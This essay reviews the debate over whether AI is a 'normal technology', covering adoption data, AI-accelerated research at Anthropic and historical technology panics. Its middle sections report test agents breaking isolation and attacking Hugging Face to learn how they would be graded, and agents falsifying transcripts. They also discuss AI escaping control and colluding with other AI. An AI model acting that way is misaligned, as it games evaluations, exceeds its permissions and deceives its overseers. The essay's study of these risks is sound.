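The steamboat example is reassuring only if society survives the accidents from which regulators learn what to do. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a very powerful company might bring down civilisation before it faced consequences in the market. They propose preventing so much power from being concentrated in one place.

It is hard to know what evidence would count against the thesis. Narayanan and Kapoor call it "almost tautological" and say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of it. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is logically correct, because Narayanan and Kapoor also need the premise that whatever slows AI today will slow much more capable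 systems.

They have become more explicit about this. In the 2025 guide, they said their thesis would hold even if AI began to improve itself, though they admitted in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave self-improving AI as the example.

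### How fast AI is spreading

The two camps disagree even about how fast AI is spreading now. One widely reported study found that 40 per cent of US adults were using generative AI in August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20 per cent for personal computers after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this comparison leaves out how much people use each technology and what it costs. Most people used generative AI so rarely that it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours, which corresponded to a rise in labour productivity of less than one percentage point. A personal computer was also expensive, while anybody could try a chatbot for free. They say that by some measures generative AI may have spread much more slowly than the PC.

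They make a similar complaint about a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months but leaves out that it took about another year to reach 200 million. In their terms, the chart shows deployment, which means making a product available, rather than diffusion, which requires people to change how they work. They accept that AI feels faster than earlier technologies, and they no longer attribute that mainly to a bias. In the 1990s, people had years to get used to the internet before they could afford it. Now each new AI feature reaches everyone at once, and people have to keep deciding whether to use it.

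The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are looking at the most cautious users, when the boldest will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital may take years to buy a sepsis tool, but its doctors can open ChatGPT on their own. The group cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. It also argues that hours of use are a poor measure of importance, because the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon.

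The point about hours is fair, since an official could settle a national policy in one session with a chatbot. The figure of 76 per cent for doctors is less secure. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but that included using it to transcribe their notes. About 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. The gap between 76 and 12 per cent is so wide that the surveys must have asked different questions or reached different doctors.

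By 2026, many more people were using AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that generative AI had reached nearly 53 per cent of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. The report estimated that by early 2026 US consumers were getting $172 billion a year in value from generative AI beyond what they paid for it. But the adoption figure, like the 40 per cent in the 2024 study, doesn't show how much those people use AI.

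In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a talk to historians published in November, technology scholar Lee Vinsel agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the pace of adoption. He calls the pattern so far "totally normal, and boring even", with people watching early adopters, trying the tool themselves, and keeping it if it helps.

But evidence about the general public doesn't rebut the AI Futures Project's main argument. In its scenario, the users who matter most are governments, armed forces and the AI companies themselves, which could use AI to speed up their own research. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own products, so the habits of ordinary firms would hardly slow them down. As evidence about governments and armed forces, the group cites a survey in which 51 per cent of government employees used AI at least several times a week, and $800 million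 in contracts that the US Defense Department signed with four AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor don't address the point about armed forces, because they left military AI out of their analysis.

### Risks that do not wait for diffusion

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's economics but not their view of safety. In 2026 he pointed out that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment was rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate. But he feared that AI would quickly become dangerous in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and thought this could justify extraordinary measures, including restrictions on what companies may release.

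Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, concede that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Their argument about misuse therefore depends on two factors other than slow diffusion: whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and how well society can withstand and recover from an attack, which they call resilience.

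Their best example is software that searches other software for security flaws. Such tools have outperformed humans for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders have benefited greatly, partly because they have better access to their own systems than attackers do. But the two authors also recall a painful period when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks.

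They oppose strict limits on who can have powerful AI, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. A ban would buy little time, and enforcing it would take ever greater government powers. They would rather pay experts to find flaws in hospital systems and screen orders for synthetic biology more carefully. But they admit that governments have so far done little of this, and that the American government isn't known for being good at it. Their optimism about misuse therefore depends partly on governments taking their advice.

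*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) announced a research organisation called STABL, which will study what slows AI's effects on society and how institutions should change. One of its examples is medicine, where enthusiasts predict that superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases and sceptics reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues think the sceptics are right about the bottleneck but want to know whether drug testing could be faster. However, the delays that hold back AI's benefits also give society time to adapt, so reformers who remove them will need to know which ones were keeping people safe.

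### Two predictions that could fail

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that experiments could in principle contradict. They predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interest. The prediction about persuasion matters for safety because an AI system that could persuade anyone to do anything could also persuade its supervisors not to stop it.

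They think forecasting differs from chess, where a machine can win by calculating more. World events depend partly on chance, and they believe the best human forecasters are already close to the smallest error anyone could achieve. A common measure of that error is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't).

Suppose the available information makes certain events 70 per cent likely. A perfect forecaster will say 70 per cent each time. When an event happens, the score is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, and when it doesn't, the score is (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49. The average is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and even a more intelligent forecaster can't lower it without better information. If a trained team already averages 0.22, an AI system can barely improve on that, but if the team averages 0.30, the AI system could do much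 better.

Scott Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027*, replied that human abilities evolved on the African savannah, where nobody needed to forecast as accurately as possible, so it would be surprising if humans had reached the limit of accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that people forecast well because of their training, data and tools, and that biology has little to do with it. They added that the smallest possible error isn't fixed, because better polls can reduce it.

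This answer makes the prediction more plausible but harder to test. If the human team may consult the AI, it can copy the AI's forecasts and so never fall far behind. A fair test would need tools fixed beforehand, the same questions and information for both sides, and a threshold for what counts as a meaningful lead. Narayanan and Kapoor specify only that the tools should be simple. They admit they aren't sure how much allowance to make for minor human failings, such as overconfidence.

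Persuasion is harder to test. They criticise the experiments in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, a study of what language models could talk people into, because the participants had little or nothing to lose. In some tests, the researchers only asked whether participants believed a claim at the end. Others involved a small sacrifice, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do willingly. The researchers acknowledged that the tests were not realistic. But no ethical researcher could run the decisive experiment, in which a machine tries to persuade volunteers to ruin themselves. Evidence would have to come from experiments with moderate stakes, or from real frauds, where it is difficult to compare AI fairly with a skilled human.

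### What both camps accept

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. It lists eleven points of agreement. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft after a two-day workshop where participants from both camps looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none.

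Their most important agreement is about what they call strong AGI, meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything those humans can do faster and more cheaply. All five authors accept that AI will be a normal technology until something like this arrives. They also agree that if companies develop and deploy it within the next decade, the world will not be normal at all. They disagree largely about whether that will happen. Kokotajlo's median estimate for its arrival was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers can't produce it in a laboratory and will need a long period of real-world feedback. They expect humans to remain better than AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

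Both camps agreed that AI might beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and neither would be much surprised if, at the end of 2029, it still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website. *AI 2027* treats high scores on some benchmarks as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such tests show much about real jobs. Both camps think AI will matter at least as much as the internet.

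They all say that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that nobody should give current AI autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test AI systems, and governments to hire people who understand those systems. They disagree about how long other safeguards can substitute for alignment. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect those safeguards to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

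Both camps also want governments to watch for AI companies that secretly automate their own research, because rapid progress that outsiders couldn't see might be catastrophic. Narayanan and Kapoor endorsed this view even though they expect such automated research to run short of real-world data.

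## The case that the past is a poor guide to AI

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself. Some of their critics think this has already started, and have other reasons to doubt that AI will follow the path of electricity. These critics make four claims. First, earlier technologies were tools, while AI systems pursue goals and take actions. Second, AI can speed up its own development. Third, people adapted to earlier technologies by using their judgement, learning new skills and persuading one another, and AI can interfere with these abilities or replace them. Fourth, earlier societies learned from their accidents, but people might not get a second chance after losing control of AI. Some of these claims could be true and others false, since AI could, for instance, speed up research and still be a tool.

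*AI is not normal technology* also makes a general argument against relying on the past. It quotes the Roman poet Lucretius, who observed that a small river seems mighty to a man who has never seen a larger one. People likewise judge what can happen by the biggest change they know of, and that standard would always rule out a bigger one. The warning is sound, but it applies equally to every invention, including those that turned out to be ordinary, so the critics still have to show what is different about AI.

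### Tools and agents

Once somebody started a power loom, all it did was weave. An AI agent, by contrast, chooses its own steps toward a goal that somebody gives it, such as fixing a bug in a program. The contrast isn't absolute, since a thermostat has a goal of sorts and an autopilot takes actions. But the designers of an autopilot decided beforehand what it could do, whereas an agent that writes and runs its own programs may try methods that its owners never thought of and would have forbidden.

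In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how an automated scorer would grade their work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, helped to investigate the incident.

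The best reply is that people supplied both the goal and the opportunity. The agents sought a passing score because OpenAI had set them a test. Many of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents' shared software did not separate its users. On this view the incident was a security failure, and engineers already know the remedy that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, which is to give each system access only to what it needs. That may well explain how the attack happened, but it doesn't make the agents tools, because a tool doesn't act on its own when someone fails to secure it. Nobody had told the agents to attack another company, and some joined in after recognising that the attack lay outside their assignment.

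The incident also weakens one of the reassurances in Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay. They argued that an AI system would have to perform reliably in less critical work long before anyone trusted it with important decisions, and that a system without common sense would fail in that earlier work. But the agents were trying to rig a test of their own abilities, and such tests offer no protection if the systems can tamper with the results.

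The AI Futures Project doubts that companies will always run the tests. It cites Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours after an untested update in 2025. The company took it down briefly, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Older technologies also helped to improve themselves, as when engineers use computers to design better computers. The AI Futures Project expects a stronger effect, recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems produces the next one faster. It calls this its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor, who expected the automation of AI research to increase gradually, without a single moment at which self-improvement arrives. The group replied that its own model contains no sudden jump either, though progress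 without a jump can still be dangerously fast.

The two camps had little to measure when they had that exchange in 2025. Since then Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has let METR examine internal data for about eleven weeks and interview roughly 15 employees. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that Anthropic seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. METR was confident that growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively estimated that help from AI accounts for about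 80 per cent of it.

The figure of two is uncertain. Lorica gives a range from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and at 1.1 there would be almost nothing to explain. The estimate falls to 1.4 when the sample includes other companies' models. "Well-specified" tasks are ones a computer program or a language model can grade, so the result may not hold for messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers, so outsiders have to take a good part of the case on trust.

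Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, which was speeding up its work. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, the company's developers were producing eight times as much code as before they had coding agents, but Anthropic conceded that this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 staff, the median estimate was that AI had multiplied their output by four, and the company thought the real number was a bit lower.

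If the doubling is real, AI must be making each researcher much more than twice as productive. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment of Anthropic, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). A model's capabilities depend on the computing power used to train it, multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. To double the total to four while computing power still contributes one, methods have to contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast.

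Better methods depend on researchers' labour and on computing power to try out their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, progress in methods rises with the square root of labour. Tripling that progress then takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. Cotra's range at this stage is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a figure of about 12, but this is a weak check because the company marked down its staff's earlier estimate. The result also depends heavily on the starting figure. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the same calculation gives 2.8 units of progress in total, 1.8 of them from methods, which takes a little over three times as much labour.

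METR's finding surprised people who follow the subject closely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, had expected a speed-up of only 15 to 30 per cent this year. Mowshowitz, a blogger who expects AI to go very badly, grants that the models Anthropic has released would also fit a single jump with otherwise the old rate of progress. The acceleration becomes clear only when METR includes models that Anthropic was using internally.

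Narayanan and Kapoor's reply doesn't depend on any of these numbers. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explained that they rarely discuss recursive self-improvement because they think obstacles outside the system would still keep it from leading to superintelligence. They argue that much useful knowledge comes from experiments on people and organisations, such as drug trials and economic policies, which society will not let anyone speed up at will. The AI Futures Project answers that better systems will learn more from less data, and that ChatGPT already has a few hundred million conversations a day to learn from. It adds that a superintelligence could persuade officials to cut red tape.

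The part about red tape assumes that the loop has already produced a superhuman persuader, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny. And if a drug's side effects take five years to appear, cleverness won't make them appear in a week. But an AI company doesn't need a drug trial to train its next model, so the outside obstacles may delay many of the benefits of AI for longer than they delay the loop.

A more immediate obstacle is that AI still can't do the most important parts of the research without people. Chan and Huamani reported METR's understanding that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to those parts of training a model. However, Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it might do so soon.

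Current models also seem to be poor at judgement. In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises them. METR's original chart had shown that the length of task leading models could complete, measured by how long the task takes people, was doubling every four months. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

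These results are compatible with METR's findings at Anthropic. A laboratory can work twice as fast with assistants with poor judgement, as long as people choose what to work on. Nobody knows how long this weakness will last. Developers have made models much better at mathematics and coding by rewarding them for correct answers, which a computer can check. But there is no such check for whether a new line of research is promising, and it may take years to find out.

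### The abilities people used to adapt

The critics argue that people's past success in adapting to technology may be a poor guide to AI, because AI could affect the judgement they rely on to adapt. When steam boilers exploded or factories maimed people, inspectors judged what had gone wrong, workers learned safer methods, and campaigners persuaded politicians to change the law. Boilers did not make the inspectors worse at their work or do it for them. If AI weakens people's judgement, or people hand their judgement over to AI, they will no longer be adapting under the same conditions. They might still succeed, but their past success would be much weaker evidence that they will.

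Printing, radio and television also affected learning and persuasion, and Orben's history of technology panics is largely about people who feared the consequences. Those technologies carried arguments that people had composed, whereas an AI system can compose arguments and adjust them to each listener. This difference is real, but its effects so far are hard to measure.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will improve human judgement. In their view, people are capable because they master tools, so an inspector with a good AI system is a better inspector. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have its help. *AI is not normal technology* objects that this makes AI inferior by definition, because any improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the person using it.

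The essay's counterexample is chess. After the world champion Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, he promoted contests in which people partnered with computers, and until at least 2017 he maintained that such teams beat the strongest computer alone. By the essay's account, the human partner had become useless by around 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people add little in chess, but attribute this to the machine's speed. The essay replies that speed was not the problem in predicting the shapes of proteins, where accuracy was stuck at about 40 per cent until the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90. This is a fair reply about speed, but laboratories can measure a protein's true shape, so an AI system can learn from the measurements. An inspector deciding whether a new kind of factory is safe enough has no such answer to consult.

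Forecasting is closer to the kind of judgement that adaptation requires, and the AI Futures Project argues that it has never had a fixed "human level". In 1980, professional pundits would have looked like the limit. Then the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified "superforecasters" who did better, and later teams and improved methods of combining forecasts did better still. The Project sees no reason why improvement should stop at the best human team. Yet the same history also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, since each advance came from people who had found better methods.

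Some evidence suggests that people already let AI make judgments for them. The tariff figures the US government announced for different countries in April 2025 made little mathematical sense, but they matched what four popular AI models recommended when people asked how to calculate a tariff policy. The government denied using AI and would not say who had calculated the tariffs. This is only a suspicion, and the match doesn't prove much because the chatbots learned from the same economics textbooks as everyone else.

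The investigation of the Hugging Face attack provides firmer evidence. The investigators had more than a thousand extremely long transcripts and only six days on OpenAI's premises, so they needed AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable", to do much of the analysis. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents under investigation had falsified small parts. The investigators did catch these falsifications, however, and published an account that others could criticise, which is how people learned from earlier accidents too.

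The same argument applies to jobs. Workers displaced by machines in the past could learn to do work that machines couldn't, often work that required more thought. *AI is not normal technology* asks what displaced workers will learn to do if machines can think and robots can do the physical work. The economist Alex Imas suggests that people will spend more on things whose value depends on a human having provided them. The essay replies that tastes change, citing the fact that film and television now earn at least 20 times as much as theatre, although it holds this view "very weakly". Employment figures can't yet settle the disagreement, because machines that could do nearly all human work don't exist.

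### Accidents that leave no second attempt

Steamboats became safer because people who had not been aboard could work out why some of them blew up. The AI Futures Project fears that the worst AI accident will leave no one able to do this. If a system far more capable than people escaped human control and resisted correction, people could not switch it off and write better rules for the next one. The group hopes for plenty of chances to learn from mistakes, but wants to prepare for a world with "exactly one chance to handle the biggest risk of all".

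Narayanan and Kapoor, who would rely on methods such as audits and limits on access, wrote in their 2025 guide that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The AI Futures Project agrees that these methods are valuable while AI is close to human level, and in its own scenario a mediocre system of control gives humanity enough time to muddle through. But it compares relying on them indefinitely to using ordinary internet security against the Israeli intelligence service. A good password is enough to stop a common criminal, but an intelligence agency facing a rival with vast resources also has to make sure that its own staff aren't working for the other side. The group also warns against expecting one AI system to defend us from another, because the two might make a deal if both have goals that conflict with ours.

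The comparison shows what would go wrong if AI became that capable, but gives no evidence that it will. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this the most speculative of the risks they discuss, meaning that the true risk might be zero and research could show this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements all but ruled out a collision. The AI Futures Project replies that being very uncertain about a danger is no reason to act as if there were none. It cites the economist Tyler Cowen, who in early March 2020 described two schools of thought about the new coronavirus. One extrapolated its exponential growth, while the other played down the threat on the grounds that most of the world does not change quickly most of the time. Covid-19 is a convenient example because the threat proved real,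 and the group partly acknowledges this by mentioning the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet, which proved unfounded.

A better reason for hope is that small accidents usually come before large ones. The attack on Hugging Face was a failure of control, but people had another chance to get it right. OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate within weeks and published its own report. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra, one of the investigators, called the attack a major warning shot but added that it "might be the last one we get". More capable agents might be better at hiding their mistakes.

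People can also learn from small accidents only if somebody finds out what happened. OpenAI set the scope of the METR investigation and could redact non-public information. The investigators admitted they had considered that their report might discourage other companies from inviting them in, although they stood by their conclusions. Air-accident investigators don't depend on invitations from airlines. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a LessWrong post about the findings, wanted AI companies to give investigators the access and editorial independence that America's National Transportation Safety Board has.

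### How much of the argument is forecast

The AI Futures Project combines these claims into a six-step argument that AI will break with the past within years. In 2025 it predicted that a self-improvement loop would begin between 2027 and 2035. The evidence is stronger for some of the steps than for others.

| Step | What people have observed | What remains a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research | METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic on well-specified tasks | Whether this extends to messier work and other companies |
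| The speed-up feeds on itself until AI can do the research without people | METR found no bottleneck, but AI was not yet making major contributions on its own | The loop and its date |
| The loop produces AI far more capable than people | AI beats people at some tasks, such as chess | Superiority at nearly everything, including judgement |
| AI companies, governments and armed forces quickly come to rely on it | AI companies rely on their own models, and many officials use chatbots | Whether they will give stronger systems real power |
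| Safeguards fail | OpenAI's agents got around their isolation during a test | Whether more capable systems could defeat much better safeguards |
| Nobody can reverse the failure | Nothing so far | The whole step |

The second step now matters most. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But research could also speed up once and then settle at the new pace, or slow down again. By her own reasoning, good ideas become harder to find and the number of human researchers grows no faster than before, so AI has to help them more and more just to maintain the doubled pace. METR found no bottleneck, which counts against a slowdown in the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so nobody outside can check it.

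Anthropic itself relies on a forecast to judge how much AI is accelerating progress. Its safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which the company meets if it either observes AI doubling the pace of progress or expects it to. Cotra thought METR's evidence showed that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing to securities regulators that it had done so, citing its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed from current models. In its account of how AI speeds up its work, Anthropic said it had not reached recursive self-improvement, which was "not inevitable" but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

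The later steps have less support. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, although it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Someone could accept all of METR's measurements and still think a catastrophe is unlikely.

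A wrong date would not refute the whole argument. The AI Futures Project says a slower timetable would only leave the problem to our children, just as earlier generations overused antibiotics and left us with resistant bacteria. Narayanan and Kapoor see little use in planning that far ahead. They argue that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but not for electricity or computers.

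A chain of uncertain steps is less likely than any single step. If each of the five steps after the first has an 80 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the whole chain has a chance of 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. If each has a 50 per cent chance, the result is about 3 per cent. Moderate disagreements about each step can therefore produce a tenfold disagreement about the outcome, even between people who accept the same observations. These numbers are illustrative, and they leave out other routes to disaster, such as the deliberate misuse of AI. But even 3 per cent is higher than the chance astronomers gave YR4 of hitting the Earth, and they kept measuring until they could rule out an impact.

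## Whether people have reacted alike in every age

Critics who expect AI to break with the past mostly argue that the machines have changed. But the "nothing is new" argument also depends on the constancy claim, that people have reacted to new technology in the same way in every age. If people have welcomed some inventions and dreaded others, their fear of AI may be a response to something about AI itself.

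### Hume's passions and Collingwood's baron

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic statement of the claim about minds in *Of Liberty and Necessity*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He wrote that "Mankind are so much the same, in all times and places" that we learn nothing new or strange about human nature from history. He argued that ambition, avarice, vanity and friendship have driven people since the beginning of the world, so anyone who wants to understand the Greeks and Romans should study the French and the English. If a traveller described a nation without avarice or ambition, Hume thought, we would know he was lying as surely as if he had described centaurs. This rule is risky because someone who treats every report of a different kind of people as a lie will never find out that he is wrong.

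Still, Hume claimed less than the "nothing is new" argument needs. He wanted to show that human actions have causes, as physical events do, and this required only a regular connection between motives and actions. He warned against expecting everyone in the same circumstances to act in precisely the same way, since characters, prejudices and opinions differ. He took differences in manners between ages as evidence of "the great force of custom and education". A scribe who copies books for a living and a student who can't afford to buy them may both want to prosper, but a printing press harms only the scribe's prospects. Two societies with the same passions could likewise react to the same machine in opposite ways.

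R. G. Collingwood, an Oxford philosopher and historian of Roman Britain, thought that Hume had mistaken the habits of one period for those of every period. In *The Idea of History*, he wrote that feudal barons behaved in fairly constant ways as long as feudal society lasted, but that one would not find the same behaviour in a different kind of society. He argued that eighteenth-century philosophers knew little about other cultures, so they took the mental habits of western Europeans in their own day for faculties that God had given to Adam. He complained that Hume described how "we" think but never discussed who "we" were.

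This is a little unfair to Hume, who did mention custom and education. Both men accepted that similar minds behave alike in similar situations, but they disagreed about how far anyone can extend a pattern. Hume thought that observations made in Paris hold for ancient Rome, while Collingwood thought a law of behaviour was not guaranteed to hold outside the period its evidence came from. If Collingwood was right, a pattern that researchers found in American worries about radio, comics and television may not apply to AI unless someone shows that society has stayed the same in the relevant respects.

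But Collingwood's objection has limits too, because he excluded appetites and impulses from history as natural processes. He could therefore have agreed with Shermer that people have always jumped at a rustle in the grass, though concluding that a railway will ruin the country takes more than an impulse. His method also requires a good deal of constancy in human minds. He held that historians understand Caesar by rethinking his thoughts, which they could hardly do if Caesar's mind had nothing in common with theirs. Neither philosopher's argument can settle how much of people's reaction to technology stays the same, because that is a question of fact.

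### Plato, the sultans and the Martians

The claim that new technology has always caused alarm usually rests on anecdotes, and three of the most popular are weak or wrong.

The oldest example concerns writing. Orben, like many others, mentions that ancient Greek philosophers worried about the damage it might do. The source is Plato's dialogue *Phaedrus*, from about 370 BCE. In it, Socrates tells a story about the Egyptian god Theuth, who has invented writing and presents it to King Thamus as a recipe for memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that it will do the reverse. Learners will stop exercising their memories and rely on marks outside themselves, and they will read a great deal without being taught, so they will seem wise when they are not.

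The warning therefore comes from a king in a story told by a character in a dialogue by Plato. Phaedrus immediately teases Socrates for making up Egyptian tales. Socrates adds his own complaint, that a written text can't answer questions or choose its readers, but he also allows that a wise man may write to store up reminders for his old age. Plato may have shared some of these doubts, but the dialogue is not evidence that the Greek public did. The doubts were also hardly a reaction to a new technology, because the Greeks had been using their alphabet for roughly four centuries.

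It isn't clear that Thamus was wrong, either. Someone who can look up a speech has less reason to learn it by heart. We could call the passage a false alarm only if we knew that memory did not suffer, and nobody tested the Greeks' memory. The *Phaedrus* contains a thoughtful argument about how a tool may affect its user, but it does not describe a panic.

The Ottoman ban on printing, a more dramatic story, appears in writing about AI. You On AI Field Guide's *The Ottoman Printing Ban* calls it "the canonical historical case of innovation resistance". In this account, Sultan Bayezid II banned the printing press throughout his empire in 1485, and Selim I reinforced the ban in 1515. Other versions give the date as 1483 and add that the penalty was death.

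While reading for a graduate examination, Kathryn Schwartz, a historian of the Middle East, came across the claim that Ottoman sultans had banned printing. She had seen many Ottoman decrees, but never one that did this. Ann Blair's *contribution to the MEBB session in tribute to Kathryn Schwartz* (2023) describes the search that followed, and Schwartz published her findings in 2017 as *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* She found two sultans' decrees about printing, and neither was a ban. In 1588 Murad III ordered his officials to protect two European merchants who were importing printed books in Arabic, Persian and Turkish, because people had been seizing their goods. In 1727 Ahmed III gave Ibrahim Müteferrika, a convert to Islam, permission to print books in Istanbul.

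Schwartz traced the citations to a 1584 French book by André Thevet, a friar who had travelled in the Near East but knew no Arabic. Thevet offered no evidence for the ban. He was not a careful author, and another man sued him for publishing a travel account without crediting its writer.

The circumstances also fit badly with a ban. According to Leber's *Dealing with Printing in Sixteenth-Century Constantinople*, Bayezid received a printed geography book as a present from Florence in 1483, the year Thevet gave. Ten years later, Sephardic Jews set up a press in Istanbul without specific permission from the sultan. *Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?* (2025) describes tax receipts printed from blocks in the 1690s. The government may have ordered them, or they may be the work of forgers, who evidently did not fear the technology.

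Still, the Ottomans were slow to adopt printing. No official Muslim press existed before 1727, and Ahmed's decree excluded books on religious subjects. In *Printing banned by Islam?*, a blog post later updated with Schwartz's documents, Pearse (2009) concludes that there was "plainly a ban in practical effect", whatever its legal form. His conclusion has some support from a sixteenth-century French traveller, who reported that Jewish printers in the empire were not permitted to print in Turkish or Arabic.

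But the lack of presses could have causes other than a ban. Luigi Marsigli, an Italian count who had lived among Ottoman soldiers as a prisoner of war, wrote that people commonly believed in a prohibition but that there was none. He said the Turks did not want to deprive their copyists of a living, and he put the number of copyists in Constantinople at 90,000. That seems high for one city, though the motive is believable. Leber adds that few Ottoman Muslims wanted printed books on secular subjects, so imports could meet the demand. What happened after 1727 supports her. Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, dates the real beginning of printing in the Turkish- and Arabic-speaking parts of the empire to the following century. If a ban had been the main obstacle, lifting it should have had a quicker effect.

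The documents are also evidence against the idea that clerics feared the press. The empire's chief religious jurist issued an opinion in favour of Müteferrika's press, and the decree appointed four religious scholars to oversee the proofreading. Ogier de Busbecq, the Habsburg ambassador in the 1550s, remarked that no nation was readier than the Turks to adopt useful foreign inventions such as cannon. He thought they made exceptions of printing and public clocks for religious reasons. Even by his account, the same people were eager for some new technologies while being reluctant about others.

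Schwartz thought the legend lasted because it was useful. Europeans liked a story in which the East was backward, and nineteenth-century Ottoman historians liked one in which printing had opened a modern age and religion had held it back. The legend is also useful today to anyone who wants an example of people resisting progress.

The third anecdote is about a radio play. On 30 October 1938, the American network CBS broadcast Orson Welles's adaptation of *The War of the Worlds*, which presented a Martian invasion as a series of news flashes. Textbooks still report that about a million listeners panicked. The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argued in Slate (2013) that almost nobody was fooled. A ratings service telephoned 5,000 households that evening and found only 2 per cent listening to the play, which was competing with a popular ventriloquist's show on another network.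 None of those listeners said they were listening to a news broadcast.

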